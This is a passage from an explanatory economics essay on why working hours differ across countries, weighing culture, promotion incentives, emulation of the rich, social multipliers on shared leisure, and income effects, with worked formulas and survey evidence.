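Alesina and colleagues object that a difference in culture should have shown up long before the 1970s. American and European workers worked about the same hours until the late 1960s. Before the First World War, according to figures they cite from Michael Huberman, American workers worked fewer hours than those in most European countries, including France and Germany. If culture alone explained the gap, American and European attitudes to work would have to have reversed since then.

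Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply that a taste for leisure reduces working hours only once people are rich enough to work less. Europeans in 1970 may have wanted more time off than Americans but worked just as much because they were poorer. As their incomes caught up, the difference in tastes would have shown in their hours.

This reply is coherent, but it requires a very strong income effect. French output per hour grew by 37 log points more than American output per hour, while French hours per working-age person fell by 32 log points relative to American hours. If catching up explains the whole change, each 1 percent rise in productivity must reduce hours by almost 0.9 percent. At that rate, American productivity growth should have cut American hours by 37 log points, but they rose by 7. If taxes explain a third of the relative fall, the required reduction drops to about 0.6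 percent, which still predicts a large fall in American hours.

The reply could work if Americans' desire for time off grows more slowly with income than Europeans' does. But then the difference in tastes is an assumption chosen to fit the data on hours, so it needs separate evidence.

The narrowing of the gap in working hours also counts against a cultural explanation, since a deep-rooted taste for leisure should not fade in twenty years. This objection applies mainly to employment, because hours per worker outside the United States did not recover. Alesina and colleagues suggest that a culture of leisure may have resulted from shorter hours, since time off is more enjoyable when other people have it too.

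### A language border in Switzerland

To measure the effect of culture, economists look for people who have different cultures but live under the same laws. Eugster, Lalive and colleagues (2017), in *Culture, Work Attitudes, and Job Search*, found such a case in Switzerland, where German is the main language on one side of an internal border and French, Italian or Romansh is the main language on the other. Within five kilometers, the share of people who speak one of these Romance languages jumps from about 20 percent to more than 80 percent. Much of the border runs through cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, so people on both sides there have the same cantonal government. Federal law sets labor rules and unemployment benefits for the whole country.

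Attitudes to work differ sharply between German-speaking and Romance-speaking Switzerland. In a 1997 survey, 77 percent of people in German-speaking cantons agreed that they would enjoy having a paid job even if they didn't need the money, compared with 52 percent in Romance-speaking cantons. In national referendums, the Romance-speaking side also gave more support to four weeks of guaranteed vacation in 1985, a 40-hour week in 1988 and a 36-hour week in 2002. Each time, support jumped at the language border.

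Eugster and colleagues compared about 60,000 spells of unemployment among Swiss men aged 25 to 59 who lived within 50 kilometers of the language border. After adjusting for differences in background and local job markets, men on the Romance-speaking side took 22 percent longer to leave unemployment than men on the German-speaking side, a difference of almost seven weeks. A government would have to raise unemployment benefits by more than 20 percent, or pay them for over a year longer, to lengthen unemployment that much.

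Employers' demand for workers doesn't seem to explain the difference, since wages, vacancies and job growth showed no significant jump at the border. Language skills don't explain it either, because the gap was about as large among men who spoke the other region's language. Men on the Romance-speaking side were less likely to find a job on their own and more likely to get one through the employment office, which suggests they searched less intensively or less effectively.

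Romance speakers' less effective job search may not reflect a stronger taste for leisure. They were in regular contact with an average of 9.6 neighbors and colleagues, compared with 11.6 for German speakers, and people often hear about jobs through such contacts.

The effect on total hours was much smaller than the effect on unemployment. At the border, men's labor force participation was 0.8 percentage points lower on the Romance-speaking side, and their working week was one hour shorter, against an average of about 44.5 hours. Longer spells of unemployment reduced total hours by only about 0.3 percent, because about 2 percent of workers became unemployed each year. Together these differences come to 3 to 4 percent of hours, about a tenth of the gap between France and the United States.

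The comparison with France and the United States is rough because it assumes that the two countries differ in culture about as much as the two sides of the Swiss border, and it leaves out women and vacations. It also ignores any effect of culture on the law. French-speaking Swiss voters who want shorter hours share their federal laws with a German-speaking majority, while voters in France can elect a government that shortens the working week.

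German-speaking Swiss also seem keener on work than French-speaking Swiss, but people in Germany work fewer hours a year than people in France. So the culture that people share through a language doesn't reliably predict how long they work in different countries.

### Immigrants and their children

Economists can also study immigrants, who live under the laws of their new country but may keep attitudes from the old one and pass them on to their children. Eugster and colleagues cite studies by Fernández and Fogli, who found that the amount married daughters of immigrants worked varied with their parents' country of origin.

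Moriconi and Peri (2019), in *Country-Specific Preferences and Employment Rates in Europe*, applied this method to men in 26 countries, mostly European. Adjusting for age, education and family background, they estimated how strongly each country's native residents agreed with the same statement, that they would enjoy a paid job even if they didn't need the money. They then took 2,686 men living outside their fathers' home countries, assigned each man the figure for his father's country, and tested whether it predicted his employment.

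They had good reason not to use the men's own answers. Men without jobs were more likely to agree strongly that they would enjoy one, perhaps because they missed working, so an economist who relied on individual answers could wrongly conclude that enjoying work causes unemployment.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the home country's preference for work was associated with a rise of 2 to 2.5 percentage points in employment. The effect on the hours of people with jobs was only about 0.4 percent, or ten minutes in a 40-hour week. So these preferences could help explain who works, but they could explain very little of why Europeans with jobs work shorter weeks.

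Moriconi and Peri conclude that preferences explain up to 24 percent of the difference in men's employment between high-employment and low-employment countries. Employment differed by 11 percentage points between a country near the top of the employment range and one near the bottom. The preference for work differed by 0.10 on their scale between a country near the top of the preference range and one near the bottom, which would change employment by 2.6 points, or 24 percent of the 11-point difference.

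But the two calculations use different pairs of countries. Hungary has the strong preference for work and Sweden the weak one, but Sweden is also the high-employment country. Preferences therefore predict that Swedish men work less than Hungarian men, but in the sample 94 percent of Swedish men and 87 percent of Hungarian men had jobs. The 24 percent measures how much preferences could matter if employment were higher where the preference for work is stronger. The same method attributes up to 90 percent of the difference to unemployment benefits, so these percentages aren't shares of a whole.

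The survey didn't include Americans. If the French and Americans differed in their preference for work as much as Swedes and Hungarians do, the estimates would imply a gap of about 5 log points in hours per person, almost all of it from employment. The actual gap is 34 log points.

The effect of the home country also fades. Among men who had lived in their new country for less than twenty years, the preference for work among people in their home country strongly predicted employment, but it had no clear effect on men who had been there longer. The effect also disappeared among immigrants' sons who had one parent born in the new country. This pattern suggests that attitudes to work adapt to a new country within a generation or so, though people who stay, or who marry natives, may already have been less attached to their old culture.

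Attitudes could also affect hours indirectly, through politics. Moriconi and Peri found that men whose families came from countries with a stronger preference for work were less likely to have joined a union, by about 3 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in that preference.

### Long hours as a bid for promotion

Americans might also work more because long hours bring larger rewards later. Bell and Freeman (2000) argue in *The Incentive for Working Hard* that people work extra hours partly to win promotions. Pay is more unequal in the United States than in Germany, so winning or missing a promotion makes a bigger difference to pay.

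NBER's *More Working Hours Raise Future Earnings* (2001) describes two imaginary workers, Hans in Germany and Hank in the United States. If Hans doesn't work especially hard, he may miss a raise, but his living standard changes little. His job is secure, and he would keep his health coverage even if he lost the job. Hank could lose both his job and his health insurance if he doesn't work hard, and could earn far more if he does. So Hank works longer hours, even if the two men value their free time equally.

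In both countries, Bell and Freeman found that people worked longer hours in occupations with more unequal pay, and that those who worked more had higher future wages and better promotion prospects. An American who raised his hours from 2,000 to 2,200 a year could expect future wages about 1 percent higher.

A 1 percent raise can be worth more over time than the immediate pay for the extra hours that led to it. A worker on $25 an hour earns $5,000 for the extra 200 hours. At 2,000 hours a year, a 1 percent raise then adds $500 a year, or $10,000 if it lasts twenty years, ignoring that people value later money less. The total reward for the extra hours is $15,000, three times the immediate pay.

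If the same hours brought a German no later reward, tripling the reward would lengthen American hours by about 7 percent, roughly a third of the gap in hours per worker between the United States and Germany. This uses the elasticity of 0.06 that Birinci and colleagues estimated for people with jobs. The true contribution is probably smaller, because extra hours raise future wages in Germany too. The 1 percent may also be too high, because ambitious people may both work longer and earn promotions for other reasons. But an elasticity estimated from taxes may understate how people respond to a chance of promotion.

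This explanation also changes how we should read surveys about work. In 1997, more Americans than Germans wanted extra hours, although Americans already worked longer weeks. Their tastes may differ, but we would also expect this result if an extra hour pays Americans more.

### Keeping up with the rich

Inequality could also lengthen hours by changing what people feel they need to buy. The economist Thorstein Veblen argued in the late nineteenth century that people display their status through what they consume. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Doing the best you can* explains that the very rich set the standard for luxury, so greater inequality can make people value goods more and free time less.

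We can illustrate this by changing Prescott's formula for well-being. Suppose people care about their own consumption minus a fraction v of what the rich consume, R. For someone who lives on an hourly wage w and has 100 hours a week to divide, the best number of working hours, leaving out taxes, is

100/(1 + α) + (α/(1 + α)) × v × R/w

With α at 1.54, a worker who ignores what the rich spend works 39 hours a week. If the worker earns $20 an hour, the rich spend $2,400 a week and v is 0.05, the worker chooses 43 hours. If the rich then double their spending, the worker chooses 47 hours, with the same wage and tastes.

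Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, found that greater inequality went with longer working hours in data on ten countries from 1963 to 1998. The effect was large, and it held when they allowed for permanent differences between countries, so a fixed cultural taste for leisure can't explain it.

Changes in unions could account for some of the link between inequality and longer hours, however. Unions tend to narrow pay differences and shorten hours, so a country where unions weaken may become more unequal and work longer without anyone copying the rich. For the same reason, we can't add the estimated effects of inequality and unions together. The timing also matches only partly. The income share of the richest Americans began to rise in the early 1980s, about a decade after the gap in hours began to open, and American hours per person have fallen since the early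 2000s although inequality has stayed high.

The promotion explanation is about incentives, since it implies that Germans would work as long as Americans if they had the same prospects of promotion. Emulation depends partly on taste, because people must care how they compare with the rich. But the French and Americans could care equally and still work different hours, because the French compare themselves with an elite that spends less.

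Studying migrants could help distinguish these explanations from inherited culture. If inequality drives hours, Hans should start working longer soon after he moves to the United States, while a cultural taste for leisure should stay with him and perhaps with his children. The men Moriconi and Peri studied fall between these two predictions, because their fathers' countries predicted whether they worked during their first twenty years abroad but not afterward.

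## Why time off depends on what others do

Emulation links people's working hours through what they buy, but other people's hours also affect one's own directly. A day off is worth more when family and friends have it too, employers need their staff at work together, and most jobs come with hours that one worker can't change alone. For each of these reasons, a whole country can cut its hours more easily than one person can. The same factors could therefore increase the effect that a tax, a law or a union agreement has on hours, and help to make it permanent.

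### Shared days off, shared workdays and fixed jobs

The weekend is the most familiar sign that people want time off together. If half of all workers took Saturday and Sunday off and the other half Sunday and Monday, commuting would be easier and offices would be empty only on Sundays. Alesina and colleagues point out that for a while Monday seemed as likely as Saturday to become the second day off, but nearly everyone in Europe and the United States settled on Saturday.

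*The Twenty-four Hour Economy or Rolled-up Sidewalks* (Biddle and Hamermesh, 2026) finds that Americans also shifted their paid work almost steadily from evenings and nights toward the usual daytime hours between 1973 and 2023, and attributes much of the shift to rising incomes. This fits the idea that people avoid working when others are free if they can afford to.

Employers also have reasons to want people to work at the same time. Between 1929 and 1931, the Soviet Union used a five-day week in which a fifth of the workforce had each day off. In the World Economic Forum's *How long should a week be?*, the economist Maya Eden says the lack of coordination made it hard to hold anyone accountable at work and lowered productivity, and the country eventually dropped the system.

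The weekend and the Soviet experiment are both about when people work. People in a country could all take the same days off and still work long hours, so the desire to share time off affects total hours only if it makes people want more time off when others have more.

Albinowski and Franaszek (2024) list several reasons why employers refuse shorter hours. An employee's work may depend on colleagues or machines being available at the same time. Training costs as much for a 20-hour job as for a 40-hour one, and an employee's knowledge may be expensive to pass on to whoever covers the remaining hours.

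Employers usually offer a fixed package of pay and hours, and a worker who wants different hours has to find a different job. In *Americans Are Overworked. Could AI Change That?*, an excerpt from a 2025 book published in Behavioral Scientist, the economist and sociologist Juliet Schor argues that there is no "market in hours". She thinks American employers prefer long hours, partly because they pay for health insurance per person. Insurance that costs $8,000 a year per worker comes to $4 an hour over a 2,000-hour year but only $3.20 over a 2,500-hour year. Extra hours from salaried staff, who made up 44 percent of American employees in 2022, cost the employer nothing. Schor also argues that people in long-hours jobs are easier to manage because they would lose more if fired.

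Many Americans, by contrast, want more hours than they get. In *Work Hours Mismatch*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2024) used records from Washington State to see which employers people chose when they changed jobs voluntarily. Among employers with similar wages, workers preferred the ones that offered longer hours. Prime-age workers valued an extra hour of free time at only 50 to 60 percent of their hourly wage, so most would have worked more at the same rate. Moving to their ideal hours would have been worth as much to the average worker as a 12 percent raise. The shortage of hours was worst at low-wage employers and in retail, restaurants and hotels.

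People can end up working fewer or more hours than they want because wages reflect a worker's average output per hour, while whether an employer wants a longer week depends on what the extra hour would add. Suppose someone produces $1,200 of output in 40 hours and earns $30 an hour. If a 41st hour would add only $20, the employer won't offer it at that wage, even if the worker wants it. If the job takes a long time to set up each day and another hour would add $35, the employer will want a longer week, even if the worker doesn't.

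### The social multiplier

Suppose a new tax would make each person cut their working week by 2 hours if everyone else's hours stayed the same. But everyone faces the tax, so friends and relatives also have more free time. That makes time off more attractive, and people cut their hours further.

Let d be the direct effect of the tax and s the change in one person's hours when average hours change by one. The total change, D, consists of the direct effect plus the response to everyone else's change:

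D = d + s × D

Solving for D gives

D = d / (1 − s)

If s is 0.4, the direct cut of 2 hours leads to a further cut of 0.8 hours, then 0.32 and so on, for a total of 3.3 hours. The factor 1 / (1 − s), which is 1.67 here, is the social multiplier.

The multiplier is one way to reconcile small responses among individuals with large differences between countries. Alesina and colleagues calculate that the multiplier would have to be 4, which requires s to be 0.75, to raise an individual elasticity of about 0.2 to Prescott's figure of about 0.8. They conclude that the multiplier can at most double the elasticity.

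Their argument starts from a formula for how much a person enjoys free time:

v₀x − v₁x² + v₂xX

Here x is the person's own free time and X is the average free time of others. The coefficient v₁ measures how quickly an extra hour off loses value as a person gets more free time, and v₂ measures how much other people's free time adds to that value. If an extra dollar is always worth the same, a person takes time off until the value of an extra hour off, v₀ − 2v₁x + v₂X, equals the value of the lost pay. Each extra hour of free time for others then adds s = v₂/(2v₁) hours to the person's own.

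If everyone has the same amount of free time, the formula becomes v₀x − (v₁ − v₂)x². If v₂ were larger than v₁, each extra hour off for everyone would bring a larger benefit than the one before, and a society could do best by not working at all. To rule this out, v₂ must be smaller than v₁, so s is below one half and the multiplier is below 2.

Alesina and colleagues consider an elasticity of 0.18 sensible for men. If we double it to 0.36, taxes would explain about two fifths of the gap in hours between France and the United States. We can't also double the elasticity of 0.38 from Birinci and colleagues, because it comes from comparing whole countries and so already includes people's responses to each other. Alesina and colleagues note that many estimates for individuals also include some of the multiplier, because economists often base them on tax changes that affected everyone.

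### How a country can get stuck with long hours

So far we have treated s as the same however much other people work. If s varies with their hours, a country can have two stable outcomes, one with long hours and one with short hours.

Suppose people can choose whether to work on Fridays, and each values a Friday's pay at $100. A Friday off is worth $40 to someone whose friends are all at work, and its value rises steadily to $160 as more people have the day off.

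| Share of others who have Friday off | Value of a Friday off | Value of a Friday's pay | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40 | $100 | Work |
| 25% | $70 | $100 | Work |
| 50% | $100 | $100 | Either |
| 75% | $130 | $100 | Take the day off |
| 100% | $160 | $100 | Take the day off |

People want Fridays off if everyone else has them off, and want to work if everyone else is working. Everyone is $60 better off with the shorter week, but no one can bring it about alone. A law that gave most people Fridays off would make them better off, and they would keep taking the day off even if the government later repealed it. This might be one reason hours per worker in Europe didn't recover when unions weakened.

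But a law limiting work could also leave people worse off. Suppose work is more productive when colleagues are there, so that a Friday's pay is worth $60 if nobody else works and $180 if everyone does. Everyone working and everyone taking Friday off are both still stable outcomes, but people are now $20 better off when they all work. The case for a legal limit therefore depends on whether people gain more from sharing time off than they lose in production.

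A limit on working hours can help even when there is only one stable outcome. If my day off makes yours more enjoyable, I will ignore that benefit when I decide how much to work. Everyone else will do the same, so people will work somewhat more than is best for them as a group. But a uniform limit also harms people who want to work more because they need the money or like their jobs.

### Evidence from couples and friends

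France's 35-hour week is an unusually good test of whether people want time off together. A 1998 law shortened the legal week from 39 hours without cutting monthly pay. Firms with more than 20 employees had until January 2000 to comply, and smaller firms had until January 2002. Firms that moved early paid lower payroll taxes. In 2002 a new government in effect stopped the transition, after firms had signed about 350,000 agreements covering some 10 million workers. Many couples therefore had one spouse on the new week and the other still on the old one. Because pay didn't fall, we can interpret any change in the second spouse's hours as a response to the first spouse's extra time off rather than to a change in income.

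Goux, Maurin and Petrongolo (2014), in *Worktime regulations and spousal labor supply*, found that employees whose firms adopted the shorter week worked about two hours less per week. Husbands of women on the shorter week cut their own hours by about half an hour, but wives barely responded when their husbands' hours fell, possibly because the wives had less control over their schedules. If wives had mainly used their extra time to take over chores from their husbands, we would expect the husbands to have worked more.

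The husbands worked less by doing less unpaid extra work or taking more of their vacation and sick leave, not by negotiating shorter hours with their employers, and their earnings didn't fall. So we know they preferred time with their wives to unpaid work, but not whether they would have given up pay for it.

In the 2011 version of the paper, Goux and colleagues estimated that each hour cut from a wife's week shortened her husband's by 0.24 hours. The figure was 0.38 hours for managers and professionals and 0.58 for fathers of young children. They put the multiplier within a household at only 1.1 to 1.3. For example, if a law directly cuts both spouses' weeks by an hour and the husband cuts another 0.24 hours in response to his wife, the couple works 2.24 hours less instead of 2, a multiplier of 1.12. For a father of young children, it would be 1.29.

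In France, self-employed people face a clearer choice between money and shared time because they get no paid holidays. Employees get more days off in some years than in others, depending on when public holidays fall. *The Value of Leisure Synchronization* (Georges-Kot, Goux and Maurin, 2024) found that when an employee gets an extra day of paid leave, a large fraction of self-employed spouses give up a day's paid work to take time off too.

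People also respond to how much free time others outside their household have. *Following the Crowd* (Georges-Kot, Goux and Maurin, 2017) used French school holidays and leave rules to find times when workers with children had more time off for reasons unrelated to what their neighbors or friends wanted. Workers in other households then wanted more time off too. The paper attributes this to the value of spending free time together, not to workplace norms.

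### Evidence from workplaces

Denmark cut income tax rates for high earners in 2010 and left them almost unchanged for people with lower incomes. Labanca and Pozzoli (2022), in *Constraints on Hours within the Firm*, used this reform to test whether fixed schedules prevent people from responding to taxes. They treated a firm as strict if its employees worked similar hours. Employees of strict firms didn't change their hours when their own taxes changed. In firms with looser schedules, hours did respond, and some of the response came from coworkers.

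An earlier version of the study, *Coordination of Hours within the Firm* (2018), estimated that low-income workers added 0.85 hours for each extra hour worked by their high-income colleagues, probably because the employer sets a common schedule. This estimate measures how one group responds to another in the same workplace, so it can't be used as s for a whole country, where it would imply a multiplier of almost 7. The findings about which firms have spillovers also changed between versions. In 2018 Labanca and Pozzoli found weaker spillovers in firms with loosely coordinated hours, whereas in 2022 they reported spillovers in firms with looser constraints.

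The finding about strict firms supports the argument that, because most jobs have fixed hours, studies of individuals understate how strongly working hours across a whole country respond to taxes. A related paper by Labanca and Pozzoli, *Hours Constraints and Wage Differentials Across Firms*, found that Danish firms with stricter constraints on hours pay higher wages, which may partly compensate workers for hours they wouldn't have chosen.

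American vacations provide weaker evidence that coworkers influence each other. Using a 2001 household survey, Alesina and colleagues found that non-union workers in right-to-work states had 0.23 weeks less vacation, or about one day, than similar non-union workers elsewhere. They suggest that people take shorter vacations when fewer of those around them have long ones. Non-union employers may instead offer more vacation where they compete with unionized firms for staff.

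These responses are probably too small for a country to have two stable outcomes. That would require s above 1 near the tipping point, so that a small change in other people's hours causes a larger change in one's own. The largest estimate for couples is 0.58, for fathers of young children. Responses to friends and coworkers would add to it, but nobody has measured all of them together. The evidence for a moderate multiplier is much stronger.

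### Are people happier with more time off?

If shorter hours solve a coordination problem, people should be more satisfied with their lives when everyone works less. Alesina and colleagues first compared Germans with full-time jobs in 2000 and found that an extra week of vacation was associated with 0.09 points more life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. When they followed the same people over time, the figure fell to 0.04, which is small and could easily be due to chance. People who take long vacations may be happier for other reasons.

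They then compared ten European countries from the early 1970s to 1995. A reduction of 100 hours a year per working-age person went with a rise of 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 3, or about a fifth of the standard deviation across countries and years. These comparisons don't adjust for income, so the gain is net of any lost earnings. That makes them more useful than comparing people with the same income, who would naturally prefer to work less.

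But happier countries might also choose shorter hours. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used the vacation days set in collective agreements to predict each country's hours, then compared the predicted hours with life satisfaction. The estimate was close to the one from simply comparing countries, but it comes from ten countries in a single year and isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Countries with contented workers may also negotiate longer vacations, so this method may not solve the problem. Alesina and colleagues warn that the evidence is far from enough to support a policy.

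### Do people want to work less?

*Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) uses a German household survey in which people say how many hours they would choose to work if their income changed accordingly. More than two-thirds of full-time employees wanted to work less than they did. In 2019 they worked 42.7 hours a week on average and wanted 37.5. Fewer than one in ten wanted more hours.

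To put a value on this mismatch, Jarosch and colleagues assume that a person's well-being is

log(c) − β × h³ / 3

where c is consumption, h is weekly hours and β measures how much the person dislikes work. They choose each person's β so that the hours the person says they want are the best choice. Take someone who earns €12 an hour after tax, works 43 hours and wants 37.5. Cutting the week to 37.5 hours costs this person €66 in pay. By this formula they would accept that loss and pay another €14 a week for the change.

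Jarosch and colleagues then calculated what would happen if the government lowered Germany's 48-hour limit one hour at a time. Each reduction helps people who want shorter hours and hurts those who want to keep working longer. The best limit was about 37 hours, with gains worth 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP. Married people, women, and people with degrees and high incomes gained most. The calculation leaves out any extra benefit from having time off together, so its case for a limit rests on fixed jobs alone.

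It also counts only what workers lose after tax. If someone earns €20 an hour and keeps €12, the government loses €8 for each hour they stop working. Shorter hours can also leave buildings and machines idle, which reduces their owners' income. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jarosch and colleagues included these losses and found that any limit below 43 hours did more harm than good if output per hour stayed the same. If output per hour rose as much as differences in pay between workers suggest, a 36-hour limit would bring a net gain of 3.9 percent of GDP. So the overall case for a 37-hour limit depends on whether people produce more per hour when they work less.

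The results also depend on how far we trust people's stated wishes. In another large German survey, the Mikrozensus, only about 5 percent of workers said they wanted to reduce their hours "with correspondingly lower earnings", and about 90 percent wanted no change. The survey Jarosch and colleagues used makes clear that the choice is hypothetical. They suspect that people answering the Mikrozensus think they are being asked whether they are actively trying to change their hours.

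The Mikrozensus question is also blunter about the pay cut, which could discourage people from saying yes. Jarosch and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which half of German workers wanted shorter hours but only 34 percent would accept lower pay for more vacation days. Many Germans probably want to work less, but the share who would accept lower pay to do so may be well below two-thirds.

In an April 2024 survey by Jarosch and colleagues, more than 40 percent of full-time American workers wanted more hours at the same hourly pay, and only slightly more than 20 percent wanted fewer. On average, the Americans wanted to work 44.6 hours a week, about seven more than Germans wanted, although full-time workers in the two countries worked similar hours. Lachowska and colleagues' study of job changes also suggests that Americans on average want more work, so the evidence doesn't come only from surveys.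 Jarosch and colleagues conclude that tighter limits on hours would be unlikely to make Americans better off.

But both kinds of evidence are about people changing their own hours while everyone else's stay the same. In the Friday example, workers with a five-day week would all refuse a Friday off at lower pay, although they would all prefer a country where nobody worked on Fridays. To find out whether Americans would like that, a survey would have to ask them about a shorter week, with less pay, for everyone.

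## Do people work less as countries get richer?

Blanchard attributes most of the fall in European hours to an income effect, meaning that people take more time off as they get richer. John Maynard Keynes relied on the same idea in 1930 when he predicted that people would work 15 hours a week within a century. That century is almost over, and workers worldwide still average 43 hours a week, according to Gethin and Saez.

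Keynes was right that people would work less as countries got richer. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* that the average worker worked about 3,200 hours a year in 1800, or more than 60 hours a week without a vacation, and works about 2,100 now. Average annual hours for everyone aged 15 to 64, with or without a job, fell from about 2,100 to 1,300. Most of the decline came between 1860 and 1980. The figures from before 1960 are rough because they come mostly from factory surveys.

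Keynes was wrong about how fast working hours would fall. Boppart and Krusell (2020) estimate in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* that hours fall by a little under 0.5 percent a year over the long run, which halves them in about 150 years. At 0.45 percent a year, a 40-hour week would take almost 220 years to shrink to 15 hours.

Counting students and retirees, adults in some countries already work close to the 15 hours a week that Keynes predicted. In 2005, adults in France, Italy, Spain and Belgium worked about 16 hours a week, and Americans 24.4, according to data reproduced in Fukui's lecture slides *Labor Supply Across Countries and Over Time* (2026). But Keynes was predicting the hours of people with jobs, and much of the fall in the average for all adults comes from the years people now spend in school and retirement.

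### When a raise shortens the week

In Prescott's formula for well-being, the income and substitution effects of a raise cancel, so people work the same hours however rich they get. To see what it takes for hours to fall, suppose a person's well-being is

c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) − h^(1+1/ε)/(1+1/ε)

where c is consumption, h is hours, γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value and ε measures how readily the person shifts hours. An extra hour earns the wage w, and each extra dollar is worth c^(−γ), so the person works until w × c^(−γ) equals the burden of one more hour, h^(1/ε). Someone who lives entirely on wages consumes w × h. Substituting this in and solving for h gives

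h = w^((1−γ)/(1/ε+γ))

The exponent is the labor supply elasticity. The formula comes from Birinci and colleagues and applies to a person whose spending all comes from take-home pay.

A raise shortens hours only if γ is above 1. Suppose a person's wage doubles and they keep working the same hours, so their consumption doubles too. If γ is 1, each dollar is worth half as much to them as before, but an hour brings in twice as many dollars, so they have no reason to change their hours. If γ is 1.23, each dollar is worth only 43 percent as much, so an hour's pay is worth 15 percent less to them than before the raise, and they work less.

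Economists who study growth mostly assumed that γ was 1, because American hours showed no net fall after the Second World War. Boppart and Krusell regard the postwar United States as an exception, and asked what kind of preferences would make hours fall steadily while consumption grows steadily. They proved that only one class does. In it, people care about consumption and about h × c^(ν/(1−ν)), where ν is a constant. When ν is positive, the same hour of work weighs more heavily on someone who consumes more. If productivity grows by a factor g each year, then

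hours next year / hours this year = g^(−ν)

and consumption grows by a factor of g^(1−ν). Hours fall if ν is above 0 and stay constant if ν is 0. Tastes never change in this account, and people work less only because they are richer.

In Fukui's figures for the United States, productivity grows by about 2 percent a year and hours fall by about 0.4 percent a year, which makes ν 0.2. Consumption then grows by 1.6 percent a year, so people take a fifth of productivity growth as time off. The first formula above belongs to the same class, with ν equal to the absolute value of the elasticity.

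### Hours in poor and rich countries

Incomes differ far more between countries today than they change within one country over a few decades, so comparing countries should make an income effect easier to see. *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues, 2019) uses labor force surveys from 48 countries and counts everyone aged 15 and over.

| | Poorest third of countries | Middle third | Richest third |
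|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per adult per week | 28.2 | 21.7 | 19.1 |
| Employment rate | 74.5% | 52.4% | 54.6% |
| Hours per worker per week | 38.4 | 41.3 | 35.1 |

Richer countries also have higher taxes, averaging 33 percent of GDP in the richest third and 15 percent in the poorest. To separate the effects of productivity and taxes, Bick and colleagues built a model that adds taxes and transfers to the well-being formula above. When they raised productivity in the average poor country to the level of the average rich one and left taxes alone, hours in the model fell from 28.2 to 21.7, which is 71 percent of the gap between the two countries. When they changed only taxes and transfers, hours fell to 24.6, or 40 percent of the gap. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the two effects interact.

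Income matters more than taxes in the model because workers in the richest third are about 16 times as productive, while taxes are only a little over twice as high. The income effect is weak, though. With γ at 1.23 and ε at 1, the elasticity of hours with respect to pay is −0.10, so doubling pay cuts hours by about 7 percent, and a 16-fold rise cuts them by about a quarter.

An elasticity of −0.10 is too small to support Blanchard's explanation of the gap between Europe and the United States, which would require one of almost −0.9. At −0.10, faster productivity growth accounts for only about 4 of the 32 log points by which French hours fell relative to American hours. Bick and colleagues say that they designed their model for differences between poor and rich countries, and that taxes may still be the main reason hours differ among rich countries.

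The 71 percent also depends heavily on what the model includes. Bick and colleagues chose γ so that the model would match hours in the poorest and richest countries after accounting for taxes. Anything else that reduces hours in rich countries therefore counts as an income effect. The estimate has independent support from a pattern that the model reproduces without being fitted to it. In most poor countries, low-wage workers work longer hours than high-wage workers, while in a few of the richest the reverse is true.

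*Structural Change in Labor Supply and Cross-Country Differences in Hours Worked* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues, 2022) adds another cause, the move from family work and self-employment into wage work. About 64 percent of workers in the poorest countries work for themselves or their families in small farms and businesses, compared with 6 percent in the richest. A family farm can use everyone for a few hours a day, but a wage job requires commuting and a job search. When a family moves into wage work, fewer of its members work, but each works longer. With this change in the model, higher productivity explains 58 percent of the gap in hours, the move into wage work 43 percent, and taxes and transfers 23 percent. Jobs also become easier to hold as countries get richer, which raises hours and offsets 24 percent of the gap.

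If GDP per adult grows by 2 percent a year for about sixty years, Bick and colleagues' model predicts that higher productivity alone would cut the average rich country's hours by 3.6 a week per adult, and that growing taxes and transfers would cut another 2.8. But if jobs also keep getting easier to hold, total hours stay about where they are, with more people working and each of them working less. This is an extrapolation, and Bick and colleagues infer how hard it is to hold a job from hours and employment rather than measuring it directly.

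Lottery winners provide a more direct test of γ. Fukui reports a 2023 study by Golosov and three coauthors, who followed 90,731 American winners. For each extra dollar of yearly income from the prize, earnings from work fell by about 52 cents. This is fairly close to the 2019 model's prediction of about 45 cents for someone who gets two thirds of their income from work.

Fukui concludes the opposite, that γ is between 0.04 and 0.8, which would make hours rise with pay. But that calculation puts 1/ε between 0.025 and 0.5, and these numbers appear to be estimates of ε itself. If ε is 0.5, the same 52 cents implies that γ is about 3. The size of the income effect is still uncertain, because the older study of modest lottery prizes that counted against Prescott's formula found a much weaker response.

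### Stable hours between the ages of 20 and 59

Gethin and Saez find that people aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, work about the same hours in poor and rich countries. They reject the idea that economic development shortens the working week. Americans of this age worked about 30 hours a week in 1900 and work about the same now.

As countries get richer, men with jobs work shorter hours and more women take paid jobs. In many countries these two large changes have exactly offset each other, so average hours per person have stayed stable. But Bick and colleagues' figures for the United States, which cover all adults, show a fall from 28 hours a week around 1900 to 24 today. The stable average and the fall can both be right if the fall is mostly among people under 20 and over 59.

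Young and old people do work less in richer countries. Gethin and Saez find that school attendance and public pensions account for this, and that national income no longer predicts hours at these ages once they control for both. Among the young, each additional percentage point of school attendance is associated with about 15 fewer minutes of work a week.

Age is therefore one reason the two studies disagree, and the countries they cover are another. The poorest third in the 2019 paper contains only ten countries. Adults worked almost 40 hours a week in Cambodia and around 24 in Malawi, Rwanda and Uganda, so the average depends a lot on which poor countries have good surveys. Gethin and Saez cover 160 countries and find 23 hours per adult in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 20 in high-income countries. Using their data, Fukui gets an elasticity of −0.08, compared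 with −0.15 from the earlier data on about 50 countries.

The studies also differ on women's hours. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016), in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, found that both men and women work fewer hours in rich countries, whereas Gethin and Saez find that the hours of women aged 20 to 59 rise with income. The choice of countries probably explains part of this. Gethin and Saez estimate that women work 12 hours a week less in a country where everyone is Muslim or Hindu than in one where nobody is, and 5.5 hours more in formerly communist countries. A small sample with few of the poor countries where women rarely have paid jobs would make it look as if women work less as countries develop.

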